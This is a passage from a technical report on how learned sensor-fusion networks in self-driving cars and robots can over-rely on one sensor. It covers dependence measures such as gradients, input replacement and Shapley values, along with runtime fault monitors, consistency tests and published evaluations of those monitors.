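To tell them apart, engineers would have to rerun the same version of the network on the raw data from both sensors. They could then replace the camera features with average ones, or give the radar data to a detector built for radar alone, and see whether the lorry was detected. This requires recordings that the car may not have kept and software that an update may have replaced. Someone would also have to request the analysis. In its letter, NHTSA requests crash recorder data, logs from the car's internal network, video, drawings of the planned path and any other relevant data source, but it does not specifically ask how much each camera influenced the output.

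Storing a fusion weight would be of limited help, because many networks have no such weight and a gate's value is not the same as the sensor's influence. Logging influence would require a separate calculation, done while driving or afterwards, and car makers have little reason to add one unless they already suspect a problem.

Flight recorders also have gaps, but investigators can fill some of them when the system's logic is written down. The recorder on the 737 MAX did not record the amber flag that appears when a pilot's airspeed display has failed. KNKT could still infer when the flag had been showing, because invalid airspeed data leaves a sawtooth pattern in the recording and a known rule links invalid data to the flag. Knowing a learned network's inputs and outputs does not reveal a rule of this kind.

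Much of the evidence about road vehicles is also secret. Tesla claimed confidentiality for the whole of one reply in the visibility investigation, so that reply has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Two other fatal crashes involved Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted the reasons from its filings. A false detection by a sensor might make a car stop in a traffic lane, but outsiders cannot tell whether that happened in either case.

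Early reports of a crash can lack basic facts. On 13 October, a Tesla hit a parked police car on a closed motorway in California, and the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not independently confirmed his account or established that any limit of the cameras was to blame.

Accident counts cannot show how common the problem is either. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate also requires a measure of exposure. NHTSA has asked for the miles driven each month in each driving mode, but the miles driven in fog or glare would be more useful, though harder to produce. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles could reflect a rare fault, rare conditions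 or drivers who usually intervened in time.

Accident records miss most cases in which a person or another system compensated for the fault. An earlier crew of the Lion Air aircraft did so by switching off the stabiliser motor. If the aircraft had been repaired properly after that flight, its faulty sensor might have appeared only in a maintenance log. Crash records also lack a matching run without the fault, which Tian and colleagues had when they tested Apollo in simulation. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct one if the logic is written down and the data survive. For a learned system, it is more practical to measure its dependence on each sensor before an accident, while the sensors still work and engineers can change one input at a time.

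## Measuring dependence on each sensor during operation

A network's dependence on each sensor changes with the scene. A detector may need LiDAR more at night than at noon, and a planner may need its cameras more at a junction than on an empty straight road. Engineers can measure dependence before the network goes into service, but the result is an average, which is a reason to measure it while the system runs as well. Using the network's own fusion weights as evidence would require the least extra computation, because many networks already compute them for every frame.

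### Why fusion weights mislead

Take the gate from the first section, which combines features as g × f_A + (1 − g) × f_B, and suppose that g is 0.8. Now multiply the output of A's encoder by four, lower the gate to 0.5 and divide the head's weights by 2.5. The combined features become

0.5 × 4f_A + 0.5 × f_B = 2.5 × (0.8f_A + 0.2f_B),

and the head cancels the factor of 2.5. Both networks give the same output, but one has a gate of 0.8 and the other a gate of 0.5. They also have the same training error, so nothing in that error favours the version with the more informative gate.

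How a gate computes its weights adds to the problem. *Optimized Gated Deep Learning Architectures for Sensor Fusion* (2018) points out that a typical gate calculates every weight from the features of all sensors mixed together. As a result, a weight may not match the sensor it scales, and a corrupted sensor can receive a large weight. Shim, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning*, call such weights unstable and report cases in which a gated network did worse than one without a gate. Attention weights have drawn similar criticism. The review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that most methods for explaining planning and prediction rely on attention, and it calls those explanations unreliable.

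The most useful measurements come from Grace-BEV, a detector by Zhang, Wang and Zuo that has two image paths, only one of which needs LiDAR. A small router computes a coefficient α from the LiDAR features, and the detector weights the LiDAR-guided path by α and the independent path by 1 − α. With working sensors, α averaged 0.81. When the researchers removed all LiDAR data, α fell only to about 0.49, even though the LiDAR-guided path had become useless. α is therefore not a direct measure of how much the detector relies on LiDAR.

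α is even harder to interpret for a single frame. Its values for clean, mildly corrupted and severely corrupted LiDAR data overlap substantially, so no threshold separates them cleanly. α also tends to rise with LiDAR point density. Even a perfect LiDAR records few points on an open road, so a low α need not indicate a fault.

The coefficient α also covers only part of the LiDAR's influence, because a later block receives the LiDAR features directly. When Zhang, Wang and Zuo removed the camera images and forced α to zero, the detector still scored 49.8 mAP, all of it from LiDAR. The router receives only LiDAR features, so α stays the same even if all the cameras go black and the detector depends entirely on LiDAR. The researchers describe α as a mixing coefficient tuned for detection, not a calibrated estimate of the LiDAR's reliability or a limit on its influence.

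The average α of 0.49 may not be exact, because it is hard to reconcile with another of their results. An empty LiDAR scan is the same in every frame, so α should be about 0.49 in all of them, and fixing it at 0.5 should change almost nothing. Yet without LiDAR, the detector scored 32.8 with the learned α and 24.1 with α fixed at 0.5.

A router can be more informative if it is trained to respond to the state of the sensors. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) degrades one sensor's data during training and trains the router to send each candidate object to a camera branch, a LiDAR branch or a combined branch. The camera branch decodes an object from camera features only, so the router's choice is better evidence of dependence than α. But the router learns only the kinds of degradation simulated in training, and the detection of an object sent to the combined branch could still depend mostly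 on one sensor.

### Gradients and replaced inputs

Other measures treat the network as a function and test how its output responds to each input. Gradient sensitivity does this for very small changes. For sensor A and a single output number y, it is

S_A = σ_A × ‖∂y/∂x_A‖,

where σ_A is the typical variation in the sensor's readings, which makes metres and pixel brightness comparable. For the two range sensors in the first section, the gradients are simply the weights, 0.96 and 0.04. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every input at once, and typically takes about twice as long as a normal forward pass. If the output is a planned path with many coordinates, engineers have to repeat the backward pass for each one or choose a summary, such as the car's position after three seconds.

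Gradients describe only the effect of small input changes, so they can miss a detector's dependence on a sensor. A detector may barely react when every LiDAR point moves by a centimetre but find nothing when the points disappear.

Mohapatra, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Learned Reliance for Selective Test-Time Adaptation of Multimodal Time Series*, use a different gradient, recorded during training, for wearable devices that combine sensors such as accelerometers and skin thermometers. They measure how sensitive the training error is to the parameters of each sensor's first layer, and each sensor's share of the total becomes its fixed reliance score. In one dataset, accelerometers had higher scores than temperature sensors, and removing them also reduced accuracy more. The researchers treat the score as a proxy for dependence that needs testing, because a high score does not mathematically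 guarantee high dependence. The score needs no extra computation during operation, but it cannot change with the scene.

Replacement measures larger changes. The monitor runs the network once normally and once with a substitute x̃_A in place of sensor A's data, then calculates the distance d between the two outputs:

D_A = d( f(x_A, x_B), f(x̃_A, x_B) ).

*Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) uses the sum of the absolute differences between the class scores. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026), which concerns language models that also read images, hides an input in several ways and averages the results. It compares the output probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It then adds the rise in error on the correct answer, which a vehicle on the road could not calculate.

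Both papers convert the results into relative scores, which can hide the size of the effect, and that size matters for safety. Suppose a planned path moves by 2 cm when the monitor replaces the LiDAR data and by 1 cm when it replaces the images. The LiDAR's share is two thirds, the same as if the path had moved by 2 m and 1 m. A monitor should therefore keep the distances themselves.

### Shapley values

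Replacing one input at a time can miss a dependence that several inputs share. If a system takes the median of three speed sensors, replacing any one of them hardly changes the result, so its dependence on each appears to be close to zero. Yet the system may have no other source of speed. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by testing each input in combination with every possible set of the others. The value of input m is

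φ_m = Σ_S [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {m}) − v(S) ],

where K is the number of inputs, v(S) is the system's performance when only the inputs in S are available, and the sum runs over all sets S that leave out m.

With two sensors, this is the average of what a sensor adds on its own and what it adds to the other sensor. The table shows this average for BEVFusion-MIT and the version of Grace-BEV built on it, using the mAP scores that Zhang, Wang and Zuo report and a score of zero for a detector with no input.

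| | BEVFusion-MIT | Grace-BEV |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both sensors | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| Score with LiDAR only | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| Score with cameras only | 0.0 | 32.8 |
| Shapley value of LiDAR | 61.55 | 49.55 |
| Shapley value of cameras | 5.35 | 18.75 |
| Drop when LiDAR is lost | 66.9 | 35.5 |
| Drop when cameras are lost | 10.7 | 4.7 |

For BEVFusion-MIT, the LiDAR's value is ½ × (56.2 − 0) + ½ × (66.9 − 0.0) = 61.55. The two sensors' values always add up to the score with both sensors, so LiDAR accounts for 92 per cent of BEVFusion-MIT's score and 73 per cent of Grace-BEV's.

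The cameras' Shapley value is more than three times as high in Grace-BEV as in BEVFusion-MIT, but losing the cameras while the LiDAR works reduces Grace-BEV's performance less. The increase in the Shapley value comes entirely from Grace-BEV's better performance with the cameras alone. A Shapley value therefore combines dependence under normal conditions with the quality of the fallback, and an engineer would usually want to know the two separately.

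A high Shapley value does not prove over-reliance either. Without LiDAR, Grace-BEV scores 32.8, about the same as the camera-only detector trained in the first stage of its development (32.6). By this report's definition, Grace-BEV has almost no over-reliance on LiDAR, even though LiDAR accounts for 73 per cent of its score. Most of that share reflects how much more the LiDAR can measure than the cameras can.

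Shapley values can also be negative, which makes shares hard to interpret. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) calculated Shapley values for language models that take in video, audio and text, corrupting inputs instead of removing them. Several models had negative values for audio, so on average they answered more accurately when the audio was corrupted.

The main obstacle to using these measures on the road is computing time, since K inputs have 2^K combinations. BEVFusion-MIT takes about 41 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre processor. The table shows the estimated time each measure would need at that speed if the passes ran one after another. In the seven-sensor case, the six cameras and the LiDAR each count as one input.

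| Measure | Passes for K inputs | Two inputs | Seven inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One forward, one backward | 0.12 s | 0.12 s |
| Replacement | K + 1 | 0.12 s | 0.33 s |
| Shapley value | 2^K | 0.16 s | 5.2 s |

Replacement can take much less computation if the substitute enters after the encoders, because only the later layers have to run again. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* reports negligible overhead for a similar reason. Replacement is probably the best compromise for most vehicles. Engineers can also replace the data from a group of sensors that a single event could disable together, such as all the cameras in low sun. This captures some of the joint effects that Shapley values account for.

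### Why operation differs from testing

In a test, researchers know where the objects are, so they can calculate how much accuracy the network loses without a sensor. On the road, nobody knows the correct answer, so a monitor can only compare the network's outputs before and after replacing a sensor's data. If a pedestrian disappears from the list of objects when the monitor replaces the LiDAR data, the comparison shows that the detection depended on LiDAR, but not whether the pedestrian exists.

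Choosing the substitute input takes as much care as choosing the distance measure. A substitute unlike the training data can change the output even if the network still has the information it needs, as black camera images did with the robot policy π0.5. The monitor would then overstate the network's dependence on that sensor.

Each substitute imitates a different fault. Empty data imitate a dead sensor, while an old frame imitates a frozen one and may make the same car appear in two places at once. Mohapatra and colleagues use a "missing" symbol that appears throughout their networks' training. This is the cleanest option because the network has learned what the symbol means, but it works only for networks trained with missing inputs.

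A low reading can also be misleading. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) notes that tests on recorded drives can understate planners' sensitivity to their images. A monitor in a moving car has a similar limitation. The car never carries out the plan made with the substitute, so the monitor measures only the initial difference between the two plans, not how that difference would grow. On a straight road, the two plans may be nearly identical.

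### A dependence monitor step by step

A monitor built on replacement could work as follows:

1. Sample a frame at regular intervals, for example once a second, and take extra samples when the planner is about to turn, brake or change lanes.
2. Replace each sensor's data, or those of a group of sensors, with a realistic substitute and run the network again.
3. Measure the change in the planned action, such as the distance between the two paths after three seconds or the difference in braking. A change in the detected objects matters less if it leaves the plan the same.
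4. Compare the change with a baseline recorded with working sensors in similar conditions, including speed, light, weather and type of road.
5. Raise an alarm only if the change stays outside its normal range for several samples.

The fourth step should check for unusually low values as well as high ones. At a junction, replacing the camera images should change the plan. If it doesn't, the planner may be extrapolating the car's speed without using them.

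The fifth step trades false alarms against delay. Suppose working sensors exceed the threshold in 1 per cent of samples, which is 36 times an hour at one sample a second. Requiring three high samples in a row would reduce the false alarms to about one every 280 hours if the samples were independent. But road scenes change slowly, so consecutive samples are correlated. If each high sample has an even chance of being followed by another, the monitor would raise four or five false alarms an hour.

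Three samples also take at least two seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 60 m. The glare in Yang and Wang's simulated drive lasted about 1.5 seconds, so this monitor would have missed it. The monitor is better suited to problems that develop slowly, such as dirt building up on a lens, or that begin with a software update or a new type of road.

### What an alarm means

High dependence on a sensor means that a fault in it would do a lot of harm, not that it has a fault. At night, for example, a detector should depend heavily on LiDAR. The alarm may even point to the wrong sensor. If mud covers the cameras, the detector has little useful data except from the LiDAR, so the plan will change more when the monitor replaces the LiDAR data. The monitor then reports unusual dependence on LiDAR, although the LiDAR is working.

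A fault can also leave dependence unchanged, as the 2 m bias in range sensor A does. Replacement can still respond to the bias if the monitor replaces A's reading with B's. The output then moves by 0.96 × 2 m, or 1.92 m, compared with about 0.5 m when both sensors work. If B has the bias and the monitor replaces its reading with A's, the output moves by only 0.08 m. This version of the measure multiplies dependence by disagreement, so it picks out the disagreements that affect the output. Identifying the faulty sensor still requires a separate test.

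Mohapatra and colleagues combine fault detection with reliance scores. A detector flags suspect sensors, and the system then calculates the remaining sensors' share of the total reliance score. If that share is large enough, the system replaces the suspect data with the "missing" symbol. Otherwise it keeps the suspect data but reduces their influence. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, the method scored 1.58 points higher than its best competitor on a 100-point accuracy measure, though it also adjusts some of the network's parameters as it runs, so the gain isn't due to the reliance scores alone. The rule keeps suspect data when the network depends on them most. That may be reasonable for recognising whether someone is walking or sitting, but a car that keeps using suspect data should probably also slow down.

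### Published tests of runtime monitors

Commercial software already monitors changes in how much a model uses each input. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a service that ranks inputs by importance during training and again in live use, and raises an alert when a score for the agreement between the two rankings falls below 0.9. This score suits a model with dozens of inputs but is too coarse for two sensors. If LiDAR's share of importance rises from 60 to 99 per cent, the ranking stays the same and the service raises no alert. Even if two sensors with shares of 60 and 40 per cent swap shares, the usual formula for this score gives 0.91, which is still above the threshold.

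*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) gives further reasons for caution about importance scores: a model may cope well with a change in an important input, and the scores can become unreliable on unfamiliar data. *FMMO* (2026) combines importance scores, estimates of accuracy and tests for changes in the data, on the grounds that each is inadequate alone. It was developed for tables of data such as people's ages, not for sensor data.

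Tests in driving have used a single camera. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict a steering network's errors from maps of the pixels that influenced its output. The second network predicted errors better from the maps than from the camera images. ThirdEye, a later monitor, needs no examples of failure. It computes a similar map for each image and raises an alarm when the map changes unusually fast.

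In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Grewal, Tonella and Stocco tested ThirdEye on 265 failures in a driving simulator, some caused by bad weather or darkness and others by deliberately flawed training. A monitor had to raise the alarm one to three seconds before the car left the road. They compared ThirdEye with SelfOracle, which checks whether an image resembles the training images, and with ensembles, which are several trained copies of the steering network whose disagreement is treated as a warning.

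| Monitor | Failures detected | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% |

About three quarters of ThirdEye's alarms were false, and it took 105 times as long per image as the ensembles. Two of the three researchers had helped to create ThirdEye, so bias against it is unlikely. Its false alarms are partly due to a low threshold, which the researchers chose because their main score gives much more weight to detection than to precision. ThirdEye did worst in mild rain, fog and snow, where it detected 75 per cent of failures and only 12 per cent of its alarms were correct. Of the conditions tested, this mild degradation is also the most similar to a silent sensor fault.

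The ensembles' good results may not carry over to over-reliance on one sensor. Wu and colleagues found that networks trained on the same sensors tend to favour the same input, so five planners that all extrapolate the car's speed could agree even when the speed reading is wrong.

No published test appears to give detection and false-alarm rates for a monitor that measures how much a vehicle depends on each of its sensors. Such a test would need to introduce silent faults while the car carries out its own plans, and to count both the failures the monitor caught early enough to act on and the false alarms per hour of driving with healthy sensors.

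## Detecting a sensor that fails silently

A sensor that fails silently raises no error code, so a system can find the fault only by comparing the sensor's data with other evidence. That evidence may be data from a second sensor, a prediction of how the machine should be moving, or a record of the sensor's normal output. Each comparison misses some faults, and a monitor that reacts quickly tends to raise many false alarms.

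### The consistency test

When two sensors measure the same distance, the simplest check is whether their ordinary errors can explain how far apart the readings are. The consistency test divides the squared disagreement by the variance expected when both sensors work:

T = (z_A − z_B)² / (σ_A² + σ_B²),

where z_A and z_B are the readings. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, T averages 1 and exceeds 6.63 in 1 per cent of comparisons. An alarm threshold of 6.63 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

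For range sensors A and B, with typical errors of 0.1 m and 0.5 m, the denominator is 0.26. The table shows T for several hidden biases in A, without random errors. The last column includes random errors because they can push a single comparison over the threshold or keep it below.

| Hidden bias in A | T | Shift in the fused estimate | Chance of an alarm per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.96 | 0.48 m | 6% |
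| 1.0 m | 3.8 | 0.96 m | 27% |
| 1.3 m | 6.5 | 1.25 m | 49% |
| 2.0 m | 15.4 | 1.92 m | 91% |

The test catches a 2 m bias almost at once. It usually misses a 0.5 m bias, nearly all of which passes into the fused estimate because A has a weight of 0.96. T reaches the threshold at a bias of about 1.3 m, but even then random errors hide the fault half the time. B alone does better than the fused estimate once the bias exceeds 0.51 m, so between 0.51 m and 1.3 m, relying on A does harm that a single comparison will probably not reveal.

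The less precise sensor, B, sets this limit. If A had no random error, the smallest bias that reaches the threshold would fall only from 1.31 m to 1.29 m. If B were as precise as A, that bias would fall to 0.36 m. A coarse backup sensor may therefore be precise enough to keep a machine running after a fault but too imprecise to reveal the fault.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the distribution of the errors. *Generalized chi-squared detector for LTI systems with non-Gaussian noise* (2019) shows how to recalculate the rate when the errors are not normally distributed. If the errors of both healthy sensors are three times their usual size in 5 per cent of comparisons, the threshold of 6.63 gives a false-alarm rate of 2.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

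### Small biases and slow drift

Averaging T over many comparisons can reveal a bias too small to detect in one. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) explains that the average stays close to 1 in a healthy system, and that a higher average points to bias or to errors larger than assumed. A bias of 0.5 m in sensor A raises the average to 1.96. With healthy sensors and independent errors, the average of 25 comparisons exceeds 1.77 only 1 per cent of the time, so a monitor with that threshold would detect the bias more than half the time. At ten comparisons a second, it would need 2.5 seconds of data.

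A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive readings and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2017) applies this test to vehicle navigation and describes the two settings an engineer has to choose. Using more samples makes the test more sensitive but slower, and raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the test miss smaller faults.

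In a Kalman filter, the usual test compares each reading with the filter's prediction. The difference is called the innovation, and the normalized innovation squared (NIS) is the squared innovation divided by the innovation's expected variance. Gammelli and colleagues recommend rejecting readings whose NIS is too high and tracking a moving average of each sensor's NIS to detect slow degradation. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) also recommends monitoring innovations over time to detect slow drift, and testing each sensor separately to find the faulty one.

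This advice can fail when one sensor dominates the estimate, because the prediction then follows that sensor. Suppose the true distance is constant and sensor A drifts by 1 cm with every reading. At each step, the filter corrects its estimate by 50 per cent of A's innovation and 2 per cent of B's, weights that match the sensors' assumed errors. After 200 readings, A is 2 m off. Its latest reading is still about 0.1 m from the prediction, while B's is 1.9 m away. A's NIS is 0.4 and B's is 13.9, so the test flags B, the healthy sensor.

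A filter that rejects readings above the threshold would do even worse. It would start to reject B when the drift reached about 1.4 m, and then run on A alone. Raising B's assumed variance, the other standard response, would also give A more influence. Comparing A directly with B shows only that the two disagree, so it avoids identifying the wrong sensor as faulty. Gammelli and colleagues also advise keeping less trusted sensors running so they remain available for fault detection and recovery.

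### Why the test needs data from before the fusion

The same problem arises if a monitor compares a sensor with the output of a learned fusion network. In the range example, a 2 m bias in A moves the output by 1.92 m, so A and the output still agree to within 0.08 m. The more the network relies on a sensor, the more closely the network's output will agree with that sensor, even if the sensor is wrong.

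Comparing features inside the network is not much safer. If one branch learned little during training, its features may contain too little information to contradict the other branch. Layers after fusion mix the inputs, so a fault in one sensor can change the features that supposedly represent the other. The consistency test also needs quantities with a physical unit and a known error variance, and features have neither.

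The monitor should therefore use raw readings or the outputs of detectors trained separately for each sensor. It can compare two range readings directly, but not a camera image with a LiDAR scan. Separate detectors can turn the image and the scan into lists of objects with positions, which the monitor can compare where the fields of view overlap. Running the detectors takes extra computing time, and their errors are harder to describe with a variance than a range sensor's.

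### Finding out which sensor is wrong

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2023), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, distinguish fault detection, which establishes that something is wrong, from fault identification, which establishes what is wrong. They use a theorem from the diagnosis of multiprocessor computers to work out how many simultaneous faults a set of tests can identify with certainty.

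Suppose each test compares two components and gives the right result unless both are faulty, in which case it may pass or fail. With N components, the tests can identify at most (N − 1)/2 simultaneous faults. With two sensors the limit is one half, so a test can reveal a conflict but cannot show which sensor caused it. Tests can identify one fault among three sensors and two among five, if enough pairs are compared.

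With three sensors A, B and C, a fault in A makes the A–B and A–C comparisons fail while B–C passes. But if A and B fail in the same way, A–B passes and the other two comparisons fail, exactly as if C were faulty. This happened on the XL Airways Airbus, whose computers rejected the only correct angle-of-attack reading.

A model of motion can stand in for the third sensor. If the wheels show that a car has moved 3 m towards a stationary obstacle, but sensor A shows the gap closing by 1 m and sensor B by about 3 m, A is probably wrong. A motion model can also catch a constant 2 m bias when it suddenly appears, but not if it was there when the car started, because a constant bias does not affect changes in distance.

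### Fault identification in a complete driving system

Antonante and colleagues applied these ideas to Apollo, the driving system that Tian and colleagues also tested. Apollo has separate obstacle detectors for camera, LiDAR and radar, and a fourth module combines their results. The researchers defined three faults for each module's output: a missing or false obstacle, an obstacle more than 2.5 m out of place, and an obstacle of the wrong class.

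They then compared every pair of outputs for each kind of fault, which gave 18 tests. A test for missing or false obstacles, for example, counts the obstacles each module reports in the area both cover, and fails if the counts differ. A diagnostic graph links each test to the faults that could make it fail. It also contains rules about the system, such as "if a module's output is wrong, the module has failed."

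The number of faults that the tests can identify with certainty depends heavily on their reliability:

- **Five faults**, if a test always fails when at least one of the faults it covers is present.
- **Three faults**, if a test may also pass when all the faults it covers are present.
- **None**, if a test may pass whenever any fault is present.

Antonante and colleagues say that only the last assumption is easy to satisfy in practice, and they used it for their own rule-based method. Their practical results therefore rest on measured accuracy, not a guarantee.

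The rule-based method looks for the smallest set of faults that could explain the failed tests. A second method, the factor graph, learns how often each test misses a fault or fails when there is no fault, then looks for the most probable set of faults. Both were compared with two simple baselines. One marks everything covered by a failed test as faulty, and the other marks whichever module comes lower in a fixed ranking of reliability: radar, fusion, LiDAR, camera.

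The comparison took place in a driving simulator, in scenes such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck or an overturned truck blocking the lane. Most of the faults were errors that Apollo's detectors made in these scenes, not damage to the sensors.

| Method | Accuracy of identification | Accuracy of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 89.1% |
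| Fixed ranking | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Blame everything | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The factor graph was the most accurate method at identification but the least accurate at detection, because it sometimes classifies a failed test as a false alarm. Most of the gap in detection accuracy came from detecting module failures. For outputs alone, its detection accuracy was 88.5 per cent, close to the other methods' 89.1 per cent.

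Accuracy can also be high when a method misses many faults, because most possible faults are absent at any given moment and correctly marking them absent raises the score. The factor graph found only 67 per cent of the faults that were present, and 85 per cent of those it reported were real. A version that compared consecutive samples found every output fault in scenes where a car cut in from the left, but only 34 per cent in scenes with traffic cones.

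The fixed ranking came within a percentage point of the factor graph without any training. But because radar is at the top of the ranking, this method never flags radar as faulty when it conflicts with another module. If the radar failed silently, the monitor would flag the healthy sensors instead. The ranking has a built-in dependence on one sensor, similar to the dependence a fusion network may learn in training.

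The learned methods may also have had an advantage, because the random split of the samples put some test samples 0.3 seconds before or after a training sample.

To show how monitoring could prevent accidents, the researchers also ran the factor graph on a scene outside the training data in which a deer crosses the road. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 m/s, the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop.

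The alarm then cleared for a few metres of driving. The deer had left the radar's field of view, and the camera and LiDAR both missed it, so no test failed. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the average warning was 7.54 seconds and there were no false alarms. Ten short runs are far too few to estimate how often false alarms would occur in ordinary driving.

### Monitors that examine one sensor at a time

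A monitor can also judge a sensor from that sensor's data alone, so it needs no second sensor to identify the faulty one. In *Improving Multimodal Object Detection with Individual Sensor Monitoring*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict from each camera image or LiDAR scan how well a detector would perform with that input alone. The system then gave more weight to the sensor with the higher predicted performance.

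In his dissertation, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), Kuhn first trained camera-only and LiDAR-only versions of AVOD, an older detector that uses both sensors. He ran each version on the training data and recorded how closely its boxes overlapped the true ones. He counted inputs with below-average overlap as failures and trained a second network for each sensor to recognise them.

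Kuhn measured how often the predictors ranked a good input above a bad one, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The camera predictor scored 88 per cent and the LiDAR predictor 66 per cent. Using the single-sensor detectors' own confidence instead gave 96 and 83 per cent respectively, but required running two extra detectors. This raised the time per frame from 0.37 to 1.07 seconds, compared with 0.43 seconds for the trained predictors.

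With the trained predictors, the average overlap between detected and true boxes rose from 78.7 to 82.3 per cent. It rose more, from 57.1 to 66.8 per cent, on frames where the LiDAR was predicted to do badly. But on those frames, the camera-only detector's overlap was 42.5 per cent, compared with 67.6 per cent on all test frames. Frames that are hard for one sensor tend to be hard for the other, perhaps because an object is hidden from both. A fusion system may therefore lose its best sensor when the other is also doing poorly.

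Kuhn's tests used frames that happened to be difficult, not injected sensor faults. Such a predictor could probably learn to recognise glare or a dirty lens if its training data contained them. It has little chance of detecting a frozen image or a LiDAR shifted by a few centimetres, because each frame looks normal on its own.

Commercial products also monitor individual sensors. According to NVIDIA's undated description of its *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)*, the software records a baseline of each camera's image quality over a set period, then scores every frame against it. It reports a camera as invalid if the images differ strongly from normal conditions, something blocks or fogs the lens, the connection fails, or too much of the video data is missing. It treats the camera as valid again when the image quality returns to normal.

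NVIDIA's description doesn't include detection or false-alarm rates. None of the listed conditions specifically covers a frozen image, and a repeated frame of good quality could match the baseline. If the lens is already dirty during the learning period, the monitor may learn to treat dirty images as normal. The software reports every camera as invalid once at each start-up, before the first frames arrive, and NVIDIA tells users to expect this. Any system that uses these reports has to ignore that first report without missing a real fault at start-up.

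A frozen signal needs a separate check. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) monitors how fast robots get through their tasks and flags a robot as stalled if its progress stays near zero for several samples, even when the NIS is normal. A camera monitor could similarly check whether successive images are identical, since noise makes a working camera's images differ even when the scene is still.

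Unusual input is also a poor indicator of a wrong result. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that some unfamiliar data is safe and some familiar data is dangerous. It recommends judging monitors by how well they catch incorrect predictions. An image-quality monitor that flags every rainy frame might score well at recognising rain, but it would help little if the detector works in rain and fails in low sun.

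### Signs of failure in the output

*When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2026) looks for faults in the system's output instead. It studies estimators that calculate a drone's position and speed by combining one main sensor with an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. When the two conflict, the estimated velocity tends to jump back and forth faster than the drone can move.

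Their monitor calculates how much of the power in the last second of velocity estimates lies at high frequencies, and raises an alarm if that amount exceeds a threshold. It doesn't require a second estimator or any knowledge of how the first one works.

The researchers recorded 23 minutes of outdoor flight with three estimators, based on LiDAR, a camera and radar. They tried thresholds set using known failures and thresholds set using only healthy data. The second kind is more practical because examples of failures are hard to collect.

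| Estimator | Failures detected, known failures used | Alarms correct | Failures detected, healthy data only | Alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 58.2% | 84.1% | 56.5% | 86.1% |
| Camera | 59.9% | 71.5% | 44.7% | 84.3% |
| Radar | 51.2% | 60.7% | 52.5% | 58.1% |

The monitor therefore missed 40 to 55 per cent of failures. These are often the faults that matter most for over-reliance. Slow drift produces a smooth velocity estimate that looks like real motion, and complete sensor dropouts often leave little high-frequency power. The camera-based estimator tends to drift before it fails, which may explain its lower detection rate with the threshold based on healthy data.

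The labels are also imperfect because, in most cases, Lanegger and colleagues treated an estimator as faulty when its velocity differed from the one the other two agreed on. The monitor itself does not compare estimators, but much of the evidence for it relies on these comparisons. The test flights were slow, averaging 0.14 m/s when the estimates were healthy, so faster flight could produce more false alarms.

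Their experiments also show why an estimator's stated uncertainty is a poor fault detector. When they made the camera-based estimator fail by flying fast and towards blank surfaces, its true error far exceeded the stated limits. Such an estimator also calculates the bias of its inertial sensors, and it can wrongly attribute a camera error to that bias. The remaining disagreement between the sensors then looks small even though the position is wrong, so a consistency test based on it would also miss the fault.

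### False alarms and delay

A false-alarm rate that looks low per decision can be high per hour. A monitor that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a rate of 0.1 per cent gives 36 false alarms an hour. The 1 per cent rate in the range example would give 360. Lanegger and colleagues set their thresholds so that 1.5 per cent of healthy data exceeded them. At ten checks a second, that would give 540 high readings an hour, although many would belong to the same episode because each check uses a full second of data.

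Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets larger faults go undetected. For range sensors A and B, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent requires raising the threshold from 6.63 to 10.83. This raises the smallest bias that reaches the threshold from 1.3 m to 1.7 m.

Engineers can instead wait for several high readings in a row. *Progress-Based Fault Detection* marks a robot as suspect after a set number of consecutive high readings and as faulty after a larger number. The robot counts as healthy again only after several normal readings, which keeps the alarm from switching on and off. The method also declares no new faults while its estimate is too uncertain.

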